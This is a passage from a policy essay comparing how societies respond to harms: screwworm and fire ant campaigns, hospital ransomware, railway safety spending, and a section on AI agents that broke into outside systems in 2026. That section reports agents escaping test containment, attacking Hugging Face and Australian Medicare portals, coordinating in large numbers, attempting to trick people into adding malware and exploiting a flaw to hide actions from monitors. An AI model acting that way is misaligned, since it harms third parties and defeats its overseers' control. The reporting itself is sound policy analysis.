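| Political support from start to finish | Ranchers, states and several countries paid for decades | Federal agencies turned against the main insecticide |

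The screwworm fails one condition if the condition is read literally, because the fly lives on many animals besides people. But Dowdle says that a refuge in other species need not prevent eradication if control measures can reach it. Sterile males can reach it because they search for females themselves. They also fly over property lines, so a rancher who does nothing can't shelter a local population the way one untreated field can shelter ants.

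The ants' biology made the problem worse. In the early 1970s, researchers reported colonies with several queens. Workers in these colonies don't defend a territory against neighbours, and the colonies can build 500 mounds per hectare, compared with 50 to 75 for single-queen colonies.

Ranchers' concentrated losses explain how the screwworm campaign got its money. Each rancher could lose valuable animals every summer, and ranchers already had associations, just as airline pilots already had a union when hijackings began. Fire ant damage is more widely spread. Drees and Gold cite an estimate that the ants cost Texas $1.2 billion a year. Farming and ranching accounted for only $90.6 million, while five urban areas bore more than $580 million, mostly in losses and treatment costs spread across many households and businesses. That division fits Olson's argument about who organises. But organised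 landowners did win a federal campaign against the ants in 1957, so a shortage of lobbying can't be the main reason the campaign failed. It had no method comparable to releasing sterile males, and its chemicals gave people who cared about wildlife and food a reason to oppose it.

Acting early might have made up for the poor method. The ants occupied far less land in 1937, when the first programme treated 2,000 acres. Drees notes that later efforts have cleared many isolated infestations, although nobody has documented a successful eradication programme. But early action wasn't necessary against the screwworm, which was already a long-established pest in the Southwest when the campaign there began. The fire ant, by contrast, had arrived within living memory, so novelty doesn't explain the difference in outcomes either.

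### The screwworm comes back

Dowdle defines eradication as a permanent worldwide end to an infection, after which control measures can stop. Elimination, in Dowdle's terms, covers only a defined area and requires continued measures. By these definitions, the United States eliminated the screwworm. The fly survived in South America and parts of the Caribbean, so keeping it out of North America meant paying for sterile flies indefinitely.

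Governments kept paying for the barrier but did not maintain reserve capacity for producing sterile flies. In 1983 a plant in Chiapas, Mexico, produced 500 million flies a week. It closed in 2012, eventually leaving only the Panama plant, which makes about 100 million a week. David Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the programme, told CNN that overconfidence was to blame. Joe Annelli, a former USDA adviser, said preparedness is hard to fund, asking, "How do you measure something that doesn't happen?" The fourth marker of suppression, that measures stay in place after a harm becomes rare, therefore applied only in part.

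The barrier failed in 2023. Panama had averaged about 25 cases a year and then recorded more than 6,500 in a single year, according to Newsroom Panama's *The United States Releases Millions of Flies over Panama Every Week*. The fly spread through Central America and reached southern Mexico in late 2024. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization names illegal livestock trade, more movement of animals and gaps in surveillance among the causes.

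The United States stopped importing Mexican cattle in November 2024. According to ABC Color's *México recupera un cuarto cruce ganadero con EE.UU. tras brote por gusano* (2026), it announced a reopening in February 2025, reversed it in May, and halted another planned reopening in July after a case farther north. Salon's *We once rid the US of this nasty parasite* (2025) reported that American officials also moved most of their sterile flies from Panama to Mexico that February. This put the flies nearer the border but left fewer of them along the narrow part of the route, which is cheap to defend.

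The screwworm fly reached Texas in June 2026. The United States had 51 cases from June to September, 36 in October and 104 in November by the 29th, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). The total of 191 includes animals in New Mexico and Arizona. Texas has restricted animal movement in parts of 45 counties. When only three cases were active, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins had credited the government's quick response. Taylor had warned in July that there could be many more cases within a year. The November surge supports his caution, although the total is still tiny compared with 1972.

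Rebuilding the supply of sterile flies will take longer than the pest took to cross Central America. A second plant opened in Mexico in June 2026 and should reach 100 million flies a week after about six months. Another is being built in Edinburg, Texas, under a $610 million contract, according to Al Bayan's *610 ملايين دولار لبناء منشأة لإنتاج «ذباب النفايات العقيم»*. The contract is about four fifths of the reported cost of the original campaign, before adjusting for inflation. FOX 26 Houston's *USDA begins hiring for new Texas fly-breeding facility to fight New World* says the plant will open in mid-2027 and eventually produce 300 million sterile males a week, but KSL reports that it won't reach full output until late 2028. The USDA is also spending $25 million on a centre in Arizona for releasing flies and offering $100 million for projects to improve production. It is testing a genetically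 altered strain that produces only males, because half the flies from existing plants are females, which don't stop wild females from breeding.

The United States has been reopening the border to Mexican cattle. The first crossing reopened on 24 August 2026 and a fourth, at Nogales, on 30 November. About 121,000 cattle had entered by then. Arizona had confirmed nine screwworm cases and the neighbouring Mexican state of Sonora reported more than 70 active ones, according to KJZZ's *Cattle imports to reopen in Nogales after New World screwworm arrives* (2026). Reopening does not necessarily mean that officials have decided to live with the pest, because a ban does less good once the fly is on both sides of the border, and inspectors now check the animals with trained dogs. Dudley Hoskins, the USDA undersecretary who attended the Nogales reopening, had said in June that the department was working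 "to eradicate the pest entirely", according to KERA News' *Two more Texas screwworm infections found in animals far apart, USDA says* (2026).

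## The response to AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

When AI agents broke into other people's computer systems in 2026, the public soon learned which companies had built them, whereas the screwworm and the fire ant had no maker to sue. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The agents in the best-known incidents were not self-sustaining, because they ran on their developers' own systems, in tests or training, and the developers could shut them down. There are no deaths in the published accounts, and the known losses were small, but governments reacted much more strongly than they do to most frauds.

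### What the agents got into

The incident that drew the most attention took place in July. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then entered OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In its technical report, OpenAI describes these actions as unintended.

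The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests they were taking, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) did not name.

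The number of agents alarmed people more than the damage did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with each other, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) recounts that one of the investigators had expected to find only a few.

In June, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian public health data entered three government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It took information that was already public and opened private files of general Medicare data. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI did not notice until August and told the government in September, through a low-level public email inbox. California later referred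 to foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", which sounds more serious than the statistics portal described in Australian accounts.

Other incidents came to light over the summer. NDTV reported that OpenAI agents had made 15,000 edits to a German wiki. On 30 July, Anthropic, a major OpenAI rival, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In August, the British government's AI Security Institute said that Anthropic and OpenAI models it was testing had tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

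In *Rogue AI*, the blogger Furze says that three of the largest AI companies admitted break-ins within a fortnight. He also says that a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. If he is right, that is more personal information than Hugging Face or Medicare is known to have lost. Anyone can run open-source agents, so there may be no large company to hold responsible for them.

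The full number of incidents is uncertain. OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. Not all of the 80-plus incidents were successful attacks on outsiders, but by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

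### Pauses at OpenAI

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers' software rewards it for success. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were both a response to the breach and part of a broader tightening of standards. It wrote that meeting those standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

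In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. California alleges that OpenAI noticed the escape within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. According to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, the pause also followed reports that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites.

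The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked. By comparison, Uber had stopped its road tests for about nine months after Elaine Herzberg's death.

OpenAI resumed frontier AI training before outsiders had confirmed all its fixes. On 22 October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

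OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, Inc. Russia mentioned reports of a delay to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI has not confirmed any connection with the break-ins.

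The same article describes a pilot programme that gives four outside organisations, including METR, access to OpenAI's internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models are hiding unwanted behaviour. It can examine only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

OpenAI made sacrifices to do all of this, which suggests it took the incidents seriously. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when the repairs were good enough to start again. Airlines had the same kind of control over passenger profiling, and it did not stop the hijackings.

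### Inquiries and a lawsuit

Officials in the United States and Australia began to respond in the late summer:

- In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026).
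- On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating AI companies, Reuters reported. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.
- On 12 October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).
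- On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of the Medicare incident.
- On 16 November, California sued OpenAI.

Australia had the strongest response relative to its loss. Its government plans a new regulator that can fine AI companies and test their models, and it will consider making it a crime for a company to fail to stop its AI from breaking the law. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare hack as minor. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Head Topics reported that OpenAI was unlikely to face any consequences.

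Some of the Australian measures are also less firm than the headlines about them. The review's third recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). In October, the government still aimed to introduce legislation on AI standards by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

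Unlike the airlines, which had fought passenger screening, OpenAI did not fight these plans. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary committee, described new internal controls and said that OpenAI would support mandatory incident reporting (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). In the United States, the company endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Reporting and audits would burden OpenAI much less than a long halt to training, so its support for them is weak evidence that it would accept stricter limits.

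In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

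If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The court could count many more violations, since the state also objects to OpenAI's statements to customers. Even so, a court order or the loss of profits would probably matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

Pennsylvania belongs to a coalition of 15 states that has demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement describes the model behind the attack as one that OpenAI had "released", but OpenAI says it was an internal research model that it never intended to offer to the public. The difference matters for regulation because, if OpenAI is right, a law that covers only the release of new models would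 not have covered the July attack.

No court had ruled on California's claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case in November. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

Newspapers and politicians routinely called these agents rogue, and several security experts objected. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, called the Hugging Face attack negligence, even though he sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. Both spoke to Gulf News for *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical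 global infrastructure*. Glyn Moody wrote in Techdirt that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues.

California bases its case on the same idea. Bonta dismissed talk of AI systems "run amok" as science fiction and called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If the agents did what their training and surroundings led them to do, the people who trained them and set up those surroundings are responsible.

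OpenAI accepts that safeguards were lacking but emphasises what the agents did. It called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This wording suits a company facing a lawsuit, but people with no stake in OpenAI partly agree. In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom discussed an article that denied the models had gone rogue, and called the incident the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching a level of agency and intelligence at which it may become catastrophically dangerous.

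The two sides are less opposed than they sound, because one is calling OpenAI negligent and the other is calling its agents rogue. If a zookeeper leaves a gate unlocked and a tiger escapes, the zoo is at fault, but the tiger is still loose. An agent also doesn't need goals of its own to be dangerous. While pursuing a goal that people had set, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

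People disagree about what would prevent another attack. Ordinary security engineering should be enough if OpenAI's carelessness explains the whole episode, but models also misbehaved in tests run by Anthropic and by the British government, so it is hard to blame one company's culture for everything. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its strengthened defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This evidence is more reassuring about monitoring than about containment, and it rests on the company's own account.

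Calling an AI agent "rogue" has not settled who gets the blame. The Australian government described the intruder as "a rogue AI agent" and, in the same announcement, raised the possibility of prosecuting companies that fail to prevent such intrusions. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

### Suppression or tolerance so far

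Members of Congress and the White House have different official aims. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several bills that would go well beyond voluntary promises. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Another bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to oversee it.

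Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would require companies to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, but a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Senate negotiators had drafted a plan in September that would also let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

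Trump has favoured voluntary measures. His executive order of 2 June, issued before the Hugging Face attack, asked agencies to set up voluntary government access to new models and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. The September accord also left enforcement to the companies. Three days before the signing, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

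The November elections strengthened the supporters of regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and 56 percent of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the poll combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about what might be built near their homes rather than about Hugging Face. The bills would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

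The response to individual incidents, at least the famous ones, looks more like suppression. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare led to official inquiries and proposals for new rules, which a stolen password or a drained bank account usually doesn't. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, assessing the causes and advising Congress.

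Most of the incidents that OpenAI has admitted drew no public response of their own, partly because few people knew about them. Requiring companies to report every escape would make more people aware of them. The reports could keep up the pressure on companies, or people could come to treat escapes as a yearly statistic, as they did with road deaths.

The losses were small, which suggests that officials were responding largely to what might come next. In its complaint, California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a botnet of AI agents could cause billions of dollars in damage. There are other possible explanations for the response. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had harmed children and coached people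 to kill themselves, and a rich, famous company attracts lawsuits over very different kinds of harm. OpenAI's behaviour after the break-ins, especially its slow disclosure, also gave officials a reason to act.

The law still does little to settle how AI companies and their victims share the costs of break-ins. OpenAI paid for its own pauses and repairs, while organisations its agents entered had to investigate their own systems. California argues that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them. Gottheimer also wants more money for the federal agency that helps defend hospitals and water systems, which would move part of the cost to taxpayers.

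Break-ins by AI agents have not become rare, so it is too early to tell whether the measures against them would stay in place if they did. OpenAI's decision to train its models without internet access is the closest to a lasting restriction. Public opposition protected airport screening in 1973, but OpenAI could restore internet access during training without asking the public, unless one of the proposed laws prevents this.

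## What the cases show about each factor

Governments reacted more strongly to the AI agent break-ins of 2026 than they do to frauds that take people's savings. The table compares the eight cases on eight factors that might explain such differences, and splits a case when parts of it had different outcomes. "Yes" means the factor should favour tolerance, so a harm with "yes" in every column should be the easiest to live with.

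| Case | Diffuse loss | No identified deaths | Private mitigation | No culprit to stop | People benefit from the source | No workable method | Little fear of escalation | Familiar | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, 1961–72 | no | no | yes | no | partly | no | partly | partly | tolerated |
| Hijacking, from 1973 | no | no | no | no | partly | no | no | yes | suppressed |
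| Road deaths | no | no | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes | tolerated |
| Robotaxi crashes | no | no | unclear | no | yes | no | yes | no | closely regulated |
| Spam | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | yes | tolerated |
| Fraud in general | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes | yes | tolerated |
| Scam compounds | no | unclear | partly | no | no | partly | yes | partly | crackdowns, but the trade goes on |
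| Worms and botnets | partly | yes | partly | partly | no | partly | no | yes | mostly tolerated |
| Screwworm | no | yes | partly | yes | no | no | yes | yes | suppressed |
| Fire ants | partly | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | tolerated after a failed campaign |
| AI agent break-ins, 2026 | no | yes | no | no | partly | unclear | no | no | strong reaction, outcome open |

These entries are judgements, made already knowing how most of the cases ended. That knowledge can lead a person to call a method workable just because it worked, or to remember a fear just because it had consequences.

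A factor is necessary for tolerance if societies never tolerate a harm without it, and sufficient if they tolerate every harm that has it. One counterexample disproves either claim. Hijacking and the screwworm are in the table because governments famously suppressed them, and spam and road deaths because people famously live with them, so nobody can infer from the table's proportions how often societies tolerate harms of a given kind.

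The factors also overlap. Spam fully meets five of the eight conditions and partly meets the other three, so we can't tell from spam which of them matters. Even if each factor were a yes or no, the eight could combine in 256 ways, and the table has only eleven rows, several from the same case. The most useful comparisons are therefore those where one harm changed while much else stayed the same.

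### Novelty, benefits and who bears the loss

Novelty explains the outcomes worst. The United States and the airlines tolerated hijacking in the 1960s, when it was new, and the country suppressed it in its twelfth year. The screwworm was also an old pest when the campaign against it began. Societies can therefore tolerate new harms and suppress familiar ones. Novelty does seem to attract attention, as it did when a robotaxi killed a cat, but the attention often passes without leading to any costly measure.

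Benefits matter more. A harm can be tolerated without offering any benefit, as fire ants and computer worms are, though hardly anyone would miss them. Nor does a benefit guarantee tolerance, since airline passengers valued walking straight onto a plane and lost that convenience in 1973. But the change added only a short wait and 59 cents to each flight, while Cincinnati's voters thought they would lose far more from a mechanical limit on every car. A benefit seems to protect a harm to the extent that controls would take the benefit away, so the lost benefit counts as part of the burden of suppression.

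A harm can be tolerated without its losses being diffuse, since a fatal crash or a £10,000 fraud falls on one household. It is harder to say whether diffuse losses are enough for a harm to be tolerated. Neither of the suppressed harms in the table has diffuse losses, but two harms are too few to establish a rule. The fire ant comes closest to a counterexample, because Congress paid for a campaign against it, and its costs later fell mostly on scattered urban households. But in 1957, large landowners were asking for the campaign.

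Better evidence comes from harms whose losses moved from one group to another. When British regulators made banks refund scam victims, the banks began to hold suspicious transfers and hire specialists. Brand owners targeted the banks that took payments for spammers after finding that spam was selling copies of their products. In both cases, an organised group with a large stake acted against a harm that scattered victims had put up with.

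Airlines, which expected to lose more from screening than from hijackers, show that organisation and a large stake are not always enough.

Private mitigation is also not necessary for a society to tolerate a harm. Scams were tolerated even though many victims got no refund and little help from the state. Mitigation isn't sufficient either, since ranchers could treat their animals' wounds, but the work was endless and they paid to have the screwworm eradicated instead. Mitigation makes tolerance more likely when it takes little effort and keeps working. Hijackings were bearable while airlines could expect to get their passengers released by obeying the hijackers. They became much less bearable after the hijackers of Southern Airways Flight 49 took the airline's ransom and kept the passengers on board.

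Ransom payments play a similar part in ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks an organisation's files until it pays. A clinic in the American Midwest had to cancel 50 chemotherapy and dialysis treatments after an attack in 2020. The negotiator Karen Sprenger told Tradeoffs (2023) that she had bargained the attackers down from $1.5 million to $435,000 over a weekend, and that the clinic soon got its files back. Tradeoffs could not independently confirm her account. The FBI tells victims not to pay, but the clinic's backups had failed and its patients could not wait. Such a payment ends the victim's emergency but also rewards the attackers.

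### Do identified deaths matter more than the number?

Societies tolerate road traffic even though it kills people, and the United States suppressed the screwworm even though it mostly harmed animals, so whether a harm kills people doesn't by itself determine whether it is tolerated. It may still be true that a few deaths of identified people move governments more than a larger number of deaths known only from statistics. Ransomware in hospitals is a way to test this, because it has caused both kinds of death.

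In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier draft counts 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The economists did not assume that the attacks killed anyone. Neprash told Tradeoffs that much American medical care does nothing for people's health, so patients might have been no worse off with less of it.

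Her team compared patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home, or died, in the preceding weeks. People still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those whose stay has ended, so that comparison alone would exaggerate the harm. The team calculated the same difference at hospitals not under attack and subtracted it. The method relies on hospitals not knowing when an attack will come, and the researchers found no hospital characteristic that predicted the week of an attack. The table gives the estimated rise in deaths in hospital, from Neprash and colleagues' published appendix and from the draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*.

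| Version | Comparison hospitals | Rise, in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Others in the same state | 0.77 | 21% |
| Draft | Hospitals attacked later | 1.2 | 36% |
| Published | Similar ones in the same state | 1.27 | 34% |
| Published | Hospitals attacked later | 1.40 | 38% |

The draft's first estimate could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), but both published estimates are statistically significant at the 1 percent level. Leaving out the two largest attacks changes the published estimates little but makes them less precise. In the draft, the 31 attacks that delayed care or diverted ambulances raised the death rate by 1.28 to 1.87 points. The draft found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died may have been close to death already, or the longer measure may have been too noisy to show the effect.

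SecureWorld (2024) puts the toll at 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years. According to Paubox, a company that sells email security, this figure comes from an earlier version of the study. It fits the two estimates in that version if about 5,500 Medicare patients were in the hospitals when the attacks began, since 0.77 percent of 5,500 is 42 and 1.2 percent is 66. With the same number of patients, the published estimates would imply about 70 to 77 deaths. The count for patients of all ages would be higher. These are statistical deaths, because nobody can tell which of the patients who died would otherwise have lived.

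Ransomware has also been linked to particular deaths. Nicko Silar was born in July 2019 at an Alabama hospital whose computers were down because of an attack. Her mother alleged in a lawsuit that staff could not see the fetal heart monitors at the nurses' station and missed signs that the umbilical cord was around the baby's neck. Nicko suffered a severe brain injury and died nine months later. The doctor had texted a colleague, "This was preventable." SecureWorld reports that the hospital denied responsibility and settled out of court.

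In June 2024, the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals in south-east London. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reports that a year later, one of the trusts confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust said a long wait for a blood test was one of several contributing factors. It told the family but would not make public the patient's age or date of death.

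Neither death became a trigger event. Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* reports that Synnovis took nearly 18 months to finish investigating what data the attackers had stolen, and that hospital trusts were still discovering in 2026 that their patients' records had been taken. Police pursued the attackers, but this was a normal response to a serious crime, not a campaign to end attacks on hospitals. Japanese officers detained a 28-year-old Russian suspect when he arrived on holiday in May 2026, and Japan extradited him to Germany that October (Cluley, 2026, *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday*).

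The American response was also slow. Attacks on health care providers rose from 43 in 2016 to 91 in 2021. In October 2023, Neprash was still predicting that hospitals would face major new minimum cybersecurity requirements within a year.

The Colonial Pipeline attack brought new rules much faster. In May 2021, ransomware led the company to shut down a pipeline that supplies much of the American East Coast's fuel. Drivers queued for petrol and some filling stations ran out. The shutdown caused no known deaths, yet within three weeks the federal government issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines.

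The pipeline stood out because millions of people noticed the disruption at once. Deaths don't explain the response, since hospitals would then have come first, and Nicko Silar's identified death would have counted for more than a petrol queue. When a hospital stopped taking patients, others nearby absorbed nearly all of its emergency cases. That was good for the patients, and the study found no detectable rise in deaths at the neighbouring hospitals, but it also meant that most residents would have seen little of the harm.

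The comparison has weaknesses. Regulators can reach a small number of pipeline companies more easily than thousands of hospitals, some of which can't afford better security. Officials may also have feared what a longer shutdown would do to the economy. The Synnovis patient remains anonymous, so that death is a poor test of what happens when people learn a victim's name and face.

Deaths of identified people have led to action in other cases. Dutch campaigners built a movement around children killed on the roads, and Uber stopped its self-driving tests after Elaine Herzberg died. In each case, an organised campaign or a company with its reputation at stake was ready to act. Without someone ready to act, a named victim seems to change little, as with the murder of Howard Franks in 1971.

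### Blame, and the price of a life on the railway

The lack of a culprit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a society to tolerate a harm. Airlines put up with hijackers whose names everyone knew, and governments worked to stamp out the screwworm even though nobody was to blame for it. Blame might still affect how much a society will pay to save a life, and British railways offer a way to check this.

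In the early 2000s, about six passengers a year died in British train accidents, while about 3,500 people died on the roads. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff collects these figures in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*. In a survey of about 1,000 people, the average guess for the railway figure was 99. Official guidance valued preventing one death at a little over £1 million. A system to stop trains from colliding after passing a red signal had cost about £585 million, or between £5 million and £20 million for each life saved. Its proposed successor would cost at least £3.6 billion, which even its defenders admitted was nearly £100 million for each passenger's life saved.

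The caution could even be deadly. After a train derailed on broken track at Hatfield, killing four people, the railway imposed speed restrictions across the network. Timetables collapsed and passengers switched to driving. One estimate, which Wolff treats with some reserve, is that the switch caused five extra road deaths in the first month.

The same money would save more lives on the roads, but Wolff argues that this makes the spending irrational only if safety policy aims only to reduce the actual risk of death. People also want to feel safe. Better information ought to calm them, but it is expensive to provide and rarely works, partly because people distrust almost everyone who might supply it. The cheapest way to reduce public anxiety could then be to spend a great deal on nearly useless safety devices, though Wolff says he is not proud of humanity for this.

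More broadly, Wolff proposes that analysts consider what causes a hazard, as well as how bad and how likely it is. The cause affects how much fear, blame and shame people attach to a death. Two equally likely deaths might then call for different spending if one results from a company's neglect and the other from the victim's own mistake, though Wolff does not settle whether the spending should differ.

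Britain's Health and Safety Executive paid for research on whether the public wants to spend more on some deaths than on others. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, report two studies that used different questions. The first asked 78 people about their own safety. Each had to choose between a small increase in the risk of dying from one cause and a small increase in the risk from another. The researchers then made the preferred increase larger until the person would switch. Suppose M_A is the money someone would give up per unit of reduction in the risk of dying from cause A, and M_B is the same for cause B. If the person is indifferent between an extra risk Δp_A and an extra risk Δp_B, then

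M_A / M_B = Δp_B / Δp_A

If someone finds an extra 10 in 50 million chance of dying in a train crash as bad as an extra 20 in 50 million chance of dying in a car crash, they value avoiding the same risk of death twice as much on a train as in a car.

Participants first answered knowing only how common each cause was, then answered again with the causes named. The difference between the two answers measured dread. They clearly dreaded murder, train accidents, drowning and fires in public places, but had little or no special dread of being hit by a car as a pedestrian. They also saw less need to reduce a risk that was already tiny, and for trains this roughly cancelled out the dread. Chilton and colleagues concluded that officials should apply the £1.38 million value already used for roads to every cause in the study.

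In the second study, people answered as citizens deciding which deaths the government should prevent. The choices varied the number and age of the victims, how long they suffered and who was to blame. Respondents gave rail passengers clear priority over people in cars. But the descriptions always made car drivers mainly responsible for their own deaths and never blamed rail passengers. For car users who were not at fault, the researchers' statistical model predicted that people would value preventing a rail death only 1.16 times as much as preventing a road death.

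Blame therefore affects what people want, mainly by making them less willing to spend on victims they hold responsible. This fits the history of American streets, where deaths became easier to accept once people learned to blame pedestrians. But a premium of 16 percent is too small to explain why the railway spent five to twenty times the usual amount per life. The railway's managers and regulators had their own reasons to spend, because the public blames a few identifiable people after a train crash, while blame for road deaths is divided among thousands of drivers. Neither study tested this explanation, and people who answer a questionnaire calmly might demand more in the week after a crash.

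So having someone to blame matters less than whether they can change a whole system. A railway company or a robotaxi operator can do that, unlike a careless driver.

### Fear of something worse

Fear of escalation makes suppression more likely, but it is not necessary and not always enough. Airlines stopped resisting passenger screening after the threat to Oak Ridge, security experts worked for years to keep Conficker's author from using the worm, and officials reacted to AI agents that had done little damage. But ranchers acted against the screwworm because of losses they had already suffered. And after a hijacker circled Washington in 1970 while fighter pilots watched him, boarding procedures stayed the same.

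Fear can also lead people to suppress only the catastrophic version of a harm and tolerate the everyday one, as they did with Conficker.

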